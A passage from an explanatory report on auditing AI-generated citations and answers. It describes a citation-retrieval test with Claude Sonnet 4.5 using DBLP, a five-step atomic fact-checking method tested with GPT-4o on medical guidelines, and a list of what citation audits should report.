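With such a record, an auditor could check the citation even if the web page later changed or disappeared. The entry for contrary evidence would also help the auditor find overstatement, which checking the supporting passage alone can miss. The record would not prove that the model relied on the passage, because the system could have added it afterwards.

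Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for such records: how many claims have evidence attached, whether the evidence supports them, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort an audit takes. Their paper does not test whether the records save time or reduce errors.

Better evidence supports letting software write the references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". It produced a perfect reference for 28.2% of them with web search, and for 47.1% when it searched the bibliographic database DBLP and wrote the reference itself. When software copied the reference from DBLP, 82.7% of the references were perfect.

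Copying prevented missing and altered details, but the model still chose the wrong paper in 15.7% of cases, versus 18.6% with web search. The test also favoured DBLP because both the papers and the correct answers came from it.

### Atomic fact-checking

A system can also audit its own answer before the user sees it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested this with GPT-4o and a collection of medical guidelines. An *atomic fact* is the smallest statement that someone can check by itself, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer." The system works in five steps:

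1. It retrieves passages from the guidelines and writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, usually about seven.
3. It searches the guidelines again for each fact and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

Medical raters compared the answers before and after these checks. In the table, sensitivity is the share of false facts that the system detected.

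| Questions | Number | Sensitivity | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital's cancer board | 40 | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

In every set, the checks improved more answers than they made worse. The largest gain was on the real cases, where 20 answers improved and 3 got worse, but only one person, working under supervision, rated these answers. Specificity was 96% or higher throughout, so the system rarely flagged a true fact.

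It still missed about half of the false facts in the three sets not used for tuning. The abstract's "80% hallucination detection rate" comes from another model, MedGemma, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected between 0% and 50% of hallucinations, depending on the set.

The researchers also tested how well GPT-4o could trace a fact to the guidelines. It ranked the right passage first for 75% of facts and in the top three for 91.9%, which would help a doctor check the answer. But the full procedure processed and generated about ten times as much text as writing the first answer. A simpler method, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, improved GPT-4o's score on an automated test by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 for atomic fact-checking. The small model Llama 3.2 3B gained 4.4 points from atomic fact-checking and 0.8 from revising its own answer.

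Vladika and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which doctors trusted AI recommendations more when they came as separate claims linked to guidelines. Greater trust could be harmful if doctors assume the system has caught every error.

### What an audit should report

Fiedler recommends that anyone who uses an automated judge report its sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, and say whether the published rate is corrected. For comparisons, the report should also give the difference in *J* between systems. An audit of citations needs several other details:

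- the system's version, the dates, the questions, and how the auditors drew the sample
- whether the rate is per citation, per claim or per document, and how they weighted it
- how much text they assigned to each citation, and how they treated partial support and secondary quotation
- separate counts for fabrications, bibliographic errors, misattributions, distortions and sources they could not open
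- how many citations people checked, whether they saw the judge's verdicts, and how often they agreed with one another
- a confidence interval that allows for clustering

Sources that auditors cannot open can change the result considerably. Suppose the auditors of the imaginary research agent draw 1,150 citations from 115 reports, fail to open 92 sources, and find that 222 of the other 1,058 citations are unsupported. The unsupported rate among the citations they checked is 21%, with an interval of about 18% to 24%. Across all 1,150, the rate could be anywhere from 19% (if every unopened source supports its claim) to 27% (if none does), before allowing for sampling error.
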